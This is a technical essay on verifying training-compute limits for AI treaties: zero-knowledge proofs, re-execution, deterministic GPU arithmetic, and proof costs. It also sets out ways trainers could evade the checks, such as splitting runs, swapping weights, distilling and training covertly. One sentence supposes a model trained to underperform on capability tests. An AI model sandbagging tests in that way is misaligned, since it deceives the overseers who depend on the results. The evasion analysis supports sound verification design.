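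The recording program is the weak point because it runs on the trainer's computer, and its keys are safe only as long as the trainer cannot decipher its obfuscated code. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. It may be good enough for the system's intended use, a public leaderboard of research models, but a state with months of access to the machine could probably extract the keys and sign a false record. Their formal proof assumes a stronger mechanism, such as a zkVM, which would bring back the computation needed to generate proofs.

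### What the checker sees

Whoever re-runs a training step needs the weights, the data and the code in readable form, which a zero-knowledge proof with a private arch_spec avoids. The designs differ greatly in how much they reveal:

| Design | Starting weights | Training data | Training procedure | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Public | Public | Public | Shown to the committee |
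| Xia and colleagues | Shown to the auditor | Sampled batches shown | Shown to the auditor | Shown to the auditor |
| Liu and Sharma | Shown to the auditor | Hashes of short passages | Hash only | Shown to the auditor |
| Cankaya | Sealed room only | Sealed room only | Sealed room only | Sealed room only |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Merkle root only | Merkle root only | Hash only | Merkle root only |

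Liu and Sharma's scheme can keep the training method secret, much as a private arch_spec does, but the weights reveal the model's dimensions. The hashes of short passages also let anyone who has a text check whether the model trained on it. Liu and Sharma included this feature so that readers can find out whether a model has seen the answers to a test. A company that treats its choice of data as a trade secret would object.

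Only the sealed room offers privacy comparable to a private arch_spec, and it relies on physical isolation instead of mathematics. The auditor's computer handles the trainer's weights and data, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A dishonest computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the other two, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

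The two approaches also fail differently. If the sealed room leaks, the trainer permanently loses its secrets. If someone learns to forge the zkVM's proofs, the auditor may accept a false total, but the specification normally stays secret. A trainer with valuable designs therefore has reason to prefer the proofs, even at a much higher price, while an auditor might feel safer with its own computer in the room.

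Governments could start with records and re-execution and add proofs later, as Cankaya suggests, but only if the early records can be used for both re-execution and proofs. The taps hash groups of packets, and a table of numbers may be split between packets at any point, so a later proof would have to reassemble the packets before it could check any arithmetic. The step proofs of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need a separate Merkle root for each table, which the trainer has to compute and publish during the run.

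## Whether a frontier run can be fixed in advance, repeated exactly and proved

Step proofs and exact re-execution both assume that a trainer can write down its procedure before the run and later repeat any step and get identical bits. But engineers change the procedure while a large model is training, and ordinary GPU software does not always produce the same bits twice. Proofs also take a lot of computation, and nobody has measured how much it would take to prove a frontier run.

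### Changes of plan during a run

While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's engineers changed the batch size and sequence length, added more recent web pages late in the run, and cut back on data that had turned out to be poor. Meta could have scheduled some of these changes from the start, but others depended on results. For example, the engineers increased the sequence length only when tests showed that the model had adapted to the current one.

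Newer reports suggest that this habit continues. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommends repeatable training partly because it helps engineers trace a sudden jump in the loss to its numerical cause and refine the model's design. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last for weeks on "rapidly evolving software stacks". The attestation specification names the versions of key software, so a trainer that installed a corrected version in week three would break its commitment.

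| Change | What a commitment would need |
|---|---|
| Larger batches, longer sequences or new data shares at planned steps | A version of the specification for each phase, with the switching steps |
| A switch that depends on a test result | The test and the pass mark in the specification, and a proof of the result |
| A restart from a saved state on the same number of GPUs | A rule for counting the repeated steps |
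| Skipping some batches after a jump in the loss | A rule for declaring the skips, perhaps with a maximum |
| New documents | A new dataset root, so a new commitment |
| A new optimiser, software version or number of GPUs | A new specification, so a new commitment |

The number of GPUs matters because the specification fixes which machines add up which gradients. A trainer can replace a broken machine with a spare. If it has no spare and continues with fewer copies of the model, the sums differ slightly.

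The formal definition by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already allows one kind of rule that reacts to the run, dynamic loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss by a factor and adjusts the factor when numbers become too large or too small for their format. The trainer commits to the rule, and the factor at each step follows from the steps before it. A trainer could commit to a rule for sequence length in the same way. The FLOPs of a step would then depend on more than the step number, so the chain would have to record each change in length.

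An unforeseen change to the procedure requires a new commitment, but the original compute limit can still apply. The trainer could publish a new specification together with the last chain value, the current weights and optimiser state, the FLOPs used so far and the old maximum. Suppose a trainer with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs does this after training the 405-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps of 16 million tokens. It has used 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and has 6.1 × 10²⁴ left. If the new procedure takes 10% more compute per step, the trainer can continue for about 143,000 steps. The paper does not describe such amendments, and each would need its own genesis proof, but a treaty partner who cares only about compute would have little reason to refuse them. A partner who also cares about limits on data or training regime might have reason to refuse, because the change may be what those limits were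 meant to prevent.

### Why repeated steps can give different bits

Chips round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last bits. If one such difference occurs in step 1,000, every later step starts from slightly different weights. The model may be just as good, but none of its later hashes will match the record.

GPU arithmetic is itself deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and gave identical bits each time. Results can vary between runs when many groups of threads add to the same number in memory in whatever order they finish. In training, this happens mainly in the backward pass, especially in attention, where many tokens contribute to the gradient for one earlier token. DeepSeek's engineers avoided this by giving each processor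 on the chip its own memory area for these contributions, then adding up the areas in a fixed order.

Intentional randomness is easier to deal with. DeepSeek, for instance, rounds some gradients up or down at random, and a trainer can reproduce the rounding by starting the random-number generator from the same seed. AMD's guide to its training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, distinguishes this less demanding kind of repeatability, with fixed seeds and settings, from bitwise determinism, which is required for comparing hashes.

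### The measured overhead

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model running on eight H100s. They divided the stored weights among the GPUs, which fetched the parts they needed during each step.

| Tokens per sequence | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
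| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time comes from attention's backward pass, which runs 23% to 82% slower in repeatable mode. The paper applies the small model's percentages to one with 405 billion parameters, but attention makes up a smaller share of a wider model's work. At a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 16% to the rest of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, but only 4% to that of Llama 3.1 405B. If the slowdown shrinks in proportion, the large model's overhead would be 2% or 3%. At Llama 3's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, attention adds 67% and the same scaling gives an overhead of more than 20%, but Meta used such long sequences only near the end of the run.

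Large models also need tensor parallelism, in which the eight GPUs of a server split each matrix product and then add their partial results. Nvidia's fastest method for this addition stopped being repeatable above 128 megabytes in the designers' tests. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a single sequence of 8,192 tokens produces 268 megabytes of partial results to add. The repeatable alternatives reduced bandwidth by 64% or 89%.

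The designers estimate in one place that the better alternative could add 6% to 10% to total training time, but say in another that the effect is probably small because the chips can calculate while they communicate. They have not tested it on a full training step. They propose a special program that always adds the eight results in the same order. *Detent* (2026), a paper on repeatable model serving, lists a related system called TBIK, which fixes the order so that the output stays the same even when the number of GPUs changes.

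### Keeping a whole software stack repeatable

Critics of exact re-execution think these percentages leave out the larger problem. Exact repetition requires every part of the software to be repeatable at once, including the training framework, the mathematical libraries, communication between machines, automatic tuning and data loading. Chipmakers keep some of this code closed, some operations have no repeatable version, and any update can change the exact results. A trainer would have to freeze all of this software for months or retest it after each update.

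DeepSeek's experience answers part of this objection. Its engineers replaced Nvidia's closed matrix library with their own and built repeatable programs for pre-training, post-training and inference. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no percentage. They also made results batch-invariant, so a token's output does not depend on what else is in the batch. This would help with audits, because a trainer could re-run one sequence on a few machines without rebuilding the whole batch.

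A post by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, shows that the company understood the problem and wrote batch-invariant programs. Supporters of determinism also cite the company as an example of production training, but the post is about inference (running a finished model), so it is not evidence about the cost of a large training run.

DeepSeek wanted determinism for debugging, and Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, also use bitwise comparison to find faults in production training. Trainers therefore have their own reasons to take on part of the burden. An audit requires more than debugging does, because it may come months later, after the trainer has updated its software. The trainer could keep a copy of the old software and some of the old chips, which seems manageable for one run. Smaller developers who rely on standard libraries would find determinism much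 harder to achieve than DeepSeek did.

A zero-knowledge proof requires knowing exactly how the GPU adds numbers, because the zkVM checker has to imitate it. Re-execution avoids this difficulty because the GPU repeats its own work. Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 differ in their internal order of addition, their rounding and their treatment of very small numbers, so each chip needs its own precompile. Engineers still have to work out how many test cases are enough to establish that a precompile matches its chip.

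### Checking products without recalculating them

The checker recalculates only a sample of the GPUs' results because checking everything would take far too long. With the 405-billion-parameter model, one step on 2,048 tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. At 90 equations per multiplication, a full check would require 2.2 × 10¹⁷ equations. Sampling reduces this to 2.6 × 10¹³, about 8,600 times fewer. The paper gives 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations for the full check, which does not agree with its own figure of 90 per multiplication.

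Freivalds' test is a faster method for exact numbers. Suppose a trainer supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals A · B. The auditor picks a random vector r and compares A · (B · r) with C · r. For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. A wrong C almost always fails if the auditor chooses r from a large enough range.

If A = (1, 1) and B = [10, 0; 0.4, 0.4], their product C is (10.4, 0.4). With r = (1, 1), B · r = (10, 0.8), and multiplying this by A gives 10.8. C · r is 10.4 + 0.4, which is also 10.8, so the test passes. If the trainer had supplied (10.4, 0.5) as C, C · r would be 10.9 and the test would fail.

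Now suppose the chip keeps only two significant digits. It rounds 10.4 to 10, so the honest result is C = (10, 0.4), and C · r rounds to 10. The other calculation still adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, gets 10.8 and rounds it to 11. The test rejects an honest result because the two calculations round at different points.

The auditor could accept small differences, but somebody would first have to prove how large rounding errors can get in an honest run and how much a cheating trainer could hide within that margin. Converting everything to exact integers doesn't help either, because the exact product is not the rounded number that the GPU used in the next operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that newer tests for approximate calculations will eventually cut the main part of the proving work by a factor of 10 to 100. Training in 8-bit integers would also make Freivalds' test usable, but they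 know of no frontier model pre-trained that way.

### What the proofs would cost

Almost all of the cost figures are calculations, made for a model like Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured on the 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing during the run | 0.5–1.5% | Target for an improved program; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
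| Total overhead for the trainer | 2–10% | Sum of the two items above; storage and proofs add little |
| Proof of one full step | 2.6 × 10¹³ equations, 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, $14,000 | Calculated for 2,048 tokens |
| Checks of a compute limit only | $15,000–25,000 | Calculated |

The proving time assumes that each GPU handles a million equations per second, which the designers concede may be optimistic. They also estimate 50 to 150 equations per multiplication, so the proofs could need up to two-thirds more GPU time for that reason alone.

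How 16 million tokens would change the estimate for a full step depends on how many products are summed in each entry. For a weight matrix with d rows and n columns and a batch of m tokens, a sampled entry of the output is a sum of d products, an entry of the gradient passed back to the previous layer is a sum of n products, and an entry of the weights' own gradient is a sum of m products. For the query matrix, d and n are both 16,384 and m is 2,048.

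With 16 million tokens, the last number rises to 16 million and the other two hardly matter. The model has 126 layers with seven such matrices each, and the checker samples 4,605 entries of each gradient, so a full step takes about

126 × 7 × 4,605 × 90 × 16,000,000 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁵ equations

That is roughly 225 times the published estimate. On 1,024 GPUs the proof would take 68 days and cost about $3.3 million. The ten complete steps in the designers' suggested mix of challenges would then cost $33 million, a third of the training budget, instead of $140,000.

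The auditor could split the batch into 7,800 pieces of 2,048 tokens and check only some of them. Proving every piece of one batch would cost over $110 million, more than the training itself. Proving ten random pieces would cost about $140,000 per step but would usually miss an error confined to 1% of the pieces. Full-step proofs therefore look affordable only if the auditor also samples within each step, which the published security analysis does not cover.

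Checks of a compute limit depend much less on these proofs. The largest item in these checks is the genesis proof, which uses a small batch. The designers estimate that a genesis proof on 128 examples costs about $1,000, apparently by treating each example as one token. With 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, the same method gives about $68,000, which is still less than 0.1% of the budget. The hashing estimate also holds for larger batches, because thousands of GPUs share the work. Each would hash about 17 gigabytes per step, which takes less than a fifth of a second at the assumed speed, while the step takes about six seconds.

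### Measured proofs of training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the estimate by Baker and colleagues, who expected zero-knowledge proofs to multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. Most of the difference comes from proving fewer steps. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed could run a 2,048-token step in about 13 seconds, while proving that step takes 26 million GPU-seconds, or two million times as long. For a step with 16 million tokens, the factor falls to about 60,000 because the checker still samples the same number of entries.

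Existing systems prove smaller tasks, and their times are measurements or sums of measurements:

| System | What it proves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training iteration of an image model with 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step with small adapters on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss of a finished model on 512 tokens, for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds |
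| zkLLMPoT | The same for a model of 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system now called VeriLoRA. It proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of a training step, but it updates only the adapters and uses exact integer arithmetic instead of the GPU's own. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocates a total of 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory during one proof. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

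Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The designers want to demonstrate this first on a model with a million parameters. They call it the riskiest item on their list because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

### Why the finished model does not reveal its compute

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the backward pass. The trainer commits to the finished model's weights, the auditor then chooses texts, and the trainer proves that the model has a certain loss on them. The published times are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations, and they exclude the 138 to 206 seconds needed to commit to the weights of the smaller models.

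The proof shows only that these weights give this loss on these texts, so any weights that do so will pass, however the trainer obtained them. If one company reached the loss with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and good data, and another with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and poor data, their proofs would be equally valid. A company could also submit a copy saved at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and continue training in private, or submit weights downloaded from somebody else without doing any training.

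Such a proof is useful if the parties care about what a model can do. But if they want to limit compute, they need evidence about the training steps that produced the model.

### Experts, reinforcement learning and several sites

The base design covers dense pre-training at one site, and many of today's strongest models fall outside it. Some are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network called the router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, the experts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes models of this kind. Microsoft AI (2026) describes another, MAI-Thinking-1, which uses only 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and was also trained with reinforcement learning.

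The router chooses experts during the run, so the specification cannot fix in advance which calculations a token will go through. The trainer would have to record every choice, and the checker would have to confirm that the router picked the experts with the highest scores and settled ties by a fixed rule. For a compute limit, the relevant quantity is the number of experts per token. If the specification sets eight but the trainer uses sixteen, the tree of initial weights is the same, so opening a weight no longer exposes the larger computation. A step proof or the extra network traffic could still expose it. Exact repetition seems easier, since DeepSeek's engineers have already made the backward pass through the experts repeatable.

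For reinforcement learning, the trainer would commit to the random seeds, the scoring method and any frozen model used for comparison, and later prove that the model produced the recorded answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would begin with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score each answer. The FLOP counter would also need the length of every answer, because longer answers take more compute. A trainer could calculate a safe maximum for compute from the longest permitted answer, but that maximum might be far above the actual total.

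Exact repetition is harder in reinforcement learning because trainers usually generate answers with different software from the software that updates the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for each token. *Detent* lists several projects that have made them match bit for bit. The overhead of repeatable generation has fallen quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version, and *Detent* presents a method that runs at close to normal speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from the earlier of these results that exact repetition of large models is a "tractable engineering problem". The evidence supports this conclusion better for generation than for training across thousands of GPUs.

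When training runs across several sites, a single auditor might not have access to all the links. The parties would need network anchors at every site and a way to combine their records that works even if one site's record is false. Some training methods let each site take dozens of steps before it exchanges an update with the others. The auditor could then infer little about the number of steps from traffic between sites, and would depend on the anchors inside each site.

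The designers think their protocol could be extended to all three cases without a redesign. That seems plausible for mixture-of-experts models and for reinforcement learning with simple scoring rules. But until somebody builds these extensions, a trainer could comply by attesting only to the dense pre-training part of its work, if it has one.

### Three years to a prototype

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until about mid-2029. It depends on a fast, repeatable version of attention, a reliable way to match network traffic to the numbers in the model, and the proof of the backward pass. They say the date holds only if specialists in cryptography, systems, hardware and machine learning make coordinated progress. They expect new verification chips to take longer.

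Some forecasters expect decisive advances in AI before then. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless a deliberate slowdown delays it. Others expect such advances much later. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the year when AI will outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century.

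If the AI Futures Project is right, governments that want to limit training runs in 2027 or 2028 will have to use declarations, existing hardware or re-execution. AI could shorten the 36 months, since much of the remaining work is writing GPU programs and searching for better proof methods. It would do less to speed up the installation of taps on every link of a cluster, or the negotiations between rival states to allow those taps.

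## Compute outside the committed run, and whether a total is worth binding

Even if every part were built, ex-ante attestation would cover only one run, from the committed weights W₀ to the last entry in the hash chain. A model's abilities can also come from compute that the trainer used before that run, on other models, or after it. A rival who reads "fewer than 10²⁵ FLOPs" on a certificate will probably think the figure covers all the compute behind the model rather than that run alone.

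### Two runs with one limit each

Suppose a trainer has promised to keep every run below 10²⁵ FLOPs but wants to train a 405-billion-parameter model with 1.9 × 10²⁵. The trainer first runs about 244,000 steps of 16 million tokens each, which uses 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and gets a valid certificate. It then commits to a second run on new data, with the final weights of the first run as W₀. The counter restarts at zero. After another 244,000 steps, the trainer has a second valid certificate and a model trained with almost twice the permitted compute.

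An auditor could compare the Merkle root of the first run's last weights with the root of the second run's W₀, but the roots won't match if the trainer changes even the last bit of one weight or reorders the neurons. In the two-layer network that illustrated the genesis proof, swapping the two rows of W₁ moves the weights but leaves every prediction the same, because both entries of W₂ are 1. If the trainer never committed to the first run, the auditor has no earlier root to compare.

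Trained weights behave differently from random ones. An untrained model spreads its predictions almost evenly, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens its loss is about ln(128,000), or 11.8, and training lowers this substantially. The genesis proof could reveal the loss on its one step as a check. A trainer could evade the check by overwriting only the output head with small random numbers, which would raise the loss again while leaving the trained layers below intact. Choi and colleagues note that statistical tests for randomness are loose enough for an attacker to pick a random-looking start close to the weights it wants to end with.

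### A public seed, a named parent or a receipt

Shavit and Choi and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, in which a public rule generates the starting weights W₀ from a short seed. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion values of W₀, none of which will resemble a trained model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan an upgrade of this kind and list what it still needs: public information about how the trainer initialised the weights, exact definitions of the initialisation methods, a fixed file format, rules for converting between number formats, and an exact procedure for drawing normally distributed numbers. They are needed because two software libraries can turn the same seed into different weights. The model's dimensions could stay private. The checker could pick 4,605 random positions in W₀ inside the zkVM and compare the weights there with those the seed produces. It would almost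 certainly detect the mismatch if 1% of the weights did not come from the seed. The Merkle openings would take about 7 million equations, far fewer than the rest of the genesis proof.

A seed rule on its own would stop honest trainers from building on older models, as the Apertus developers did for version 1.5. To allow this, a trainer could name the earlier run as a parent. The new commitment would then carry over the last chain value and the total so far, as it would after a mid-run change of plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest part of this for reinforcement learning, where the specification would cite the commitments of the frozen comparison model and of any trained model that scores the answers. They do not say that the totals should be added together, so the counting rule would have to require it.

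When a model has two parents, adding their compute totals can double-count training they share. Suppose a trainer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on a base model, continues it in two separate runs of 2 × 10²⁴ each, and averages the two resulting models. The correct total is 9 × 10²⁴. Adding the parents' totals would give 1.4 × 10²⁵, because both include the base model's compute.

A dishonest trainer could leave out a run's parent, so the two rules must apply together. Every run must start from a public seed or a named parent, and every chain of parents must lead back to a seed. FlexHEG receipts don't rely on the trainer to name anything, since the log accompanies the weights, but they exist only for chips with the device.

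| Rule for W₀ | What happens to the second run in the example |
|---|---|
| None | It gets a valid certificate for 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| Public seed | The genesis proof fails |
| Named parent, one limit of 10²⁵ for both runs | The counter starts at 9.5 × 10²⁴ and reaches the limit after about 12,900 steps |
| Hardware receipts | The log shows 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or 810 gigabytes of unexplained outside data |

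### Swapping the weights after the start

A trainer could also start honestly from a public seed and, at step 100, replace the weights with ones already trained. Only one step in the record would then be false, and a sample of 1,000 steps out of 257,000 would find it 0.4% of the time. The network anchor might detect the loading of the new weights, but an honest restart also loads saved weights.

Choi and colleagues simulated this kind of splice by joining two training runs of GPT-2. The weights changed by an unusually large amount at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data used before it. When the attacker instead invented a series of checkpoints between the two sets of weights, the loss could look normal, but the memorization test still detected the fraud. These tests require the weights and the data, so an auditor without access to them would need the trainer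 to prove the results.

A check that takes less compute might help. Common optimisers move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. If the checker compared a few random weights before and after every step, a trainer would have to spread the swap over many steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and weights that have to move by 0.02, the swap would take at least 200 steps. A sample of 1,000 steps would then include at least one false step about 54% of the time. That is much better than 0.4% but still a weak guarantee, and the published design has no such check.

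### Compute that arrives as data

The dataset root fixes the training text but does not show how much compute went into producing it. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for one good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. If a trainer did all the searching first and committed to the moves as a dataset, the counter would record 0.2% of the work. AlphaGo Zero needed a steadily improving network to find better moves, but a trainer could imitate this by alternating short committed runs with uncommitted periods of data generation.

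They would count the search, because the moves depend on the model's current state and would be much less useful to other trainers. They would leave out generated data that other trainers could reuse. The Commission's rule depends on whether the trainer publishes the data, so the parties to an attestation would have to choose between the two rules.

Distillation can bring in even more compute. A small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each next token. Take a student the size of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, with 15 trillion tokens of text and a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

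- Training the student takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.
- Running the teacher over the same text takes 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 1.2 × 10²⁵.
- Training the teacher took 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The total is therefore 6.3 × 10²⁴, 1.8 × 10²⁵ or 5.6 × 10²⁵, depending on what is counted. If the teacher runs during the student's training steps, its operations belong in the specification and the counter includes them. But if the trainer stores the teacher's probabilities in the dataset beforehand, the counter does not include those operations, although the student learns the same thing. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the teacher uses to compute the probabilities, while the Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

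To cover both cases, the commitment could list every generated part of the dataset, with the model that produced it and the number of tokens produced, including discarded ones. It could then cite each model's entry in a register of large models. Inspectors would also need the usage records of the machines that ran the generating models, since nobody can reliably tell from a text how much compute produced it.

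Outside models complicate this further. To fit its Tülu 405B model to human preferences, the research institute AllenAI collected answers from a pool of external models and had another capable model grade them. A trainer in that position may not know how much compute went into training those models. Erben and colleagues consider it partly intractable to assign the training compute of such helper models to the final model.

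### After the last step and on other machines

The certificate doesn't cover what the trainer does with the finished weights. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but that post-training made up about 20% of the total for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If post-training made up 20% of the total, a model whose certified run used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs would have taken 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOPs altogether.

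To catch this, someone has to check the model in use as well as the run. Cankaya gives the example of a treaty rule requiring developers to commit to every checkpoint and get approval for each model before deploying it, even internally. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of the model's answers with the registered weights. FlexHEG chips could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could use them.

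If the weights leave the monitored chips unencrypted, other people can fine-tune them or merge them with other models. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute, and they recommend a cautious limit on which models may leave unencrypted. Parties worried about what 10²⁵ FLOPs can produce might therefore release only models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOPs.

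Hidden training on other machines is the largest gap, and no proof about a committed run can close it. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, but uses all of it to train one model. At 40% of peak speed, the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B could perform 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 100 days, while the fifth declared as training would account for only 1.1 × 10²⁵. The developer could also get an accurate certificate for a run on the declared fifth and train something else on the rest.

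Finding such runs requires an account of all the work at each site and a register of the sites. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks do under money-laundering rules, and that regulators keep a database of large clusters. These measures work less well for chips that have already been sold. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that monitoring requires, and that governments might not be able to locate them. The number of missing chips limits how small a run any scheme can reliably detect. About 2,900 missing H100s would be enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOPs in 100 days.

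### Cankaya's objection to totals

Cankaya expects that verifying only aggregate figures, such as total training FLOPs, would be "not sufficient" against covert development or deployment, even if registers and inspections closed all these gaps and the parties knew the true total for every model.

The reason is what rival states might want to agree on. Apart from registration and approval, Cankaya's examples include keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns or help with biological weapons. A FLOP total gives almost no information about any of these. Cankaya considers secretly running an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, and it requires no training. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass on the monitored machines, so that auditors can later screen a sample of the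 records for whatever the agreement prohibits.

Whether this defeats a compute limit depends on the agreement. If the parties agree to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOPs, as Scher and colleagues propose, the total is the figure they need. They also need to know that nobody is training in secret, which a certificate for one declared run can't show. So a compute limit also requires records of other workloads, though much coarser ones than Cankaya asks for. Knowing roughly how many FLOPs each job used and whether it was part of a larger one would be enough. Cankaya's more detailed records would let the parties add rules later without installing new equipment, but the sealed room would have to handle far more of the trainer's secrets.

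### Why equal totals can give unequal models

There is good evidence that training compute affects a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs achieved lower loss. Between 2018 and 2024, the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold each year, and their abilities grew with it. Compute also partly predicts average performance across many tasks, but it is a poor predictor of performance on any single task, and a few dangerous tasks may matter most for a treaty.

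In 2025 they judged that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Reinforcement learning is one cause. Post-training used a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's compute but improved its reasoning far more than that share would suggest, although they caution that this is a single case. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data also raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. The small models still lacked larger models' ability to reason across different subjects, and the 2% may not include the compute used to produce the synthetic data.

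Compute at the time of use is another cause. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1, do better when they write more intermediate steps before answering. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens per question instead of 1,000, each answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁴, while the training total stays the same. A billion of the long answers would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than twice the compute used to train the model. A limit on training does not restrict the compute spent on answers, and the trainer can use the best answers as data for the next model.

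Better algorithms also let trainers get more out of each FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would after two years permit models that had previously needed 9 × 10²⁵. This is a serious problem for a law or treaty that keeps the same number for years, but a smaller one for a single committed run, because the specification fixes the algorithm at the start. Keeping the specification private makes the scheme acceptable to trainers, but it also means that a rival who sees only the FLOP limit can't tell whether the trainer has found a method three times better than its own.

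Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research to their compute limits because they accept that capability at a given scale keeps rising. Verifying that nobody is looking for better algorithms would be much harder than counting chips. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to favour compute-efficient methods, so a limit may also push developers towards the techniques that the count leaves out.

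### The case for counting anyway

They still regard training compute as the best available measure before deployment. A trainer can estimate it before the run, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and it identifies the few companies that can afford the largest runs. Compute is also hard to do without, because a trainer with much less of it will build a weaker model than it otherwise could have, and companies have tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of spending less.

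The obvious alternative to a compute limit is to test what the model can do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require automatic tests during training and stop the run if the model scores too high. But a trainer might teach its model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Testing also requires an existing model, whereas a compute limit can apply before the first training step.

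How good the measure has to be depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Erben and colleagues want to use it as a filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOPs so that officials are not overwhelmed by older ones. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the AI Act lets the Commission designate it anyway. A ban has no such fallback unless the parties write one into it, which helps to explain why MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than the threshold Erben and colleagues recommend. An attested limit of 10²⁵ is well suited to the filter, but for a ban the parties would need a large safety margin or additional limits.

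### Whether claims about regime and data help

The additional limits could be the other ex-ante claims, such as a promise to use no reinforcement learning or to cap the share of some kind of data. These claims give some information about how the trainer used its compute. Petrie and colleagues doubt that knowing only whether a model went through reinforcement learning is very useful, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how training methods affect safety.

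A separate budget for each regime seems more promising. A trainer might promise to use at most 10²⁵ FLOPs in total and at most 5 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning, including the compute used to generate the model's answers. The running counter could track both once the protocol covers reinforcement learning. Shavit goes further with rules that combine several properties. For example, a model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on programming tasks could not score above a set level on chosen tests.

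These claims partly address the objection about capability, because they stop a trainer from moving its whole budget to the most productive method. They do not limit compute at the time of use. They also cover only the run, so a trainer could keep a promise of no reinforcement learning and then begin it after receiving the certificate. They are also harder to check, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to need denser sampling than a claim about total compute.

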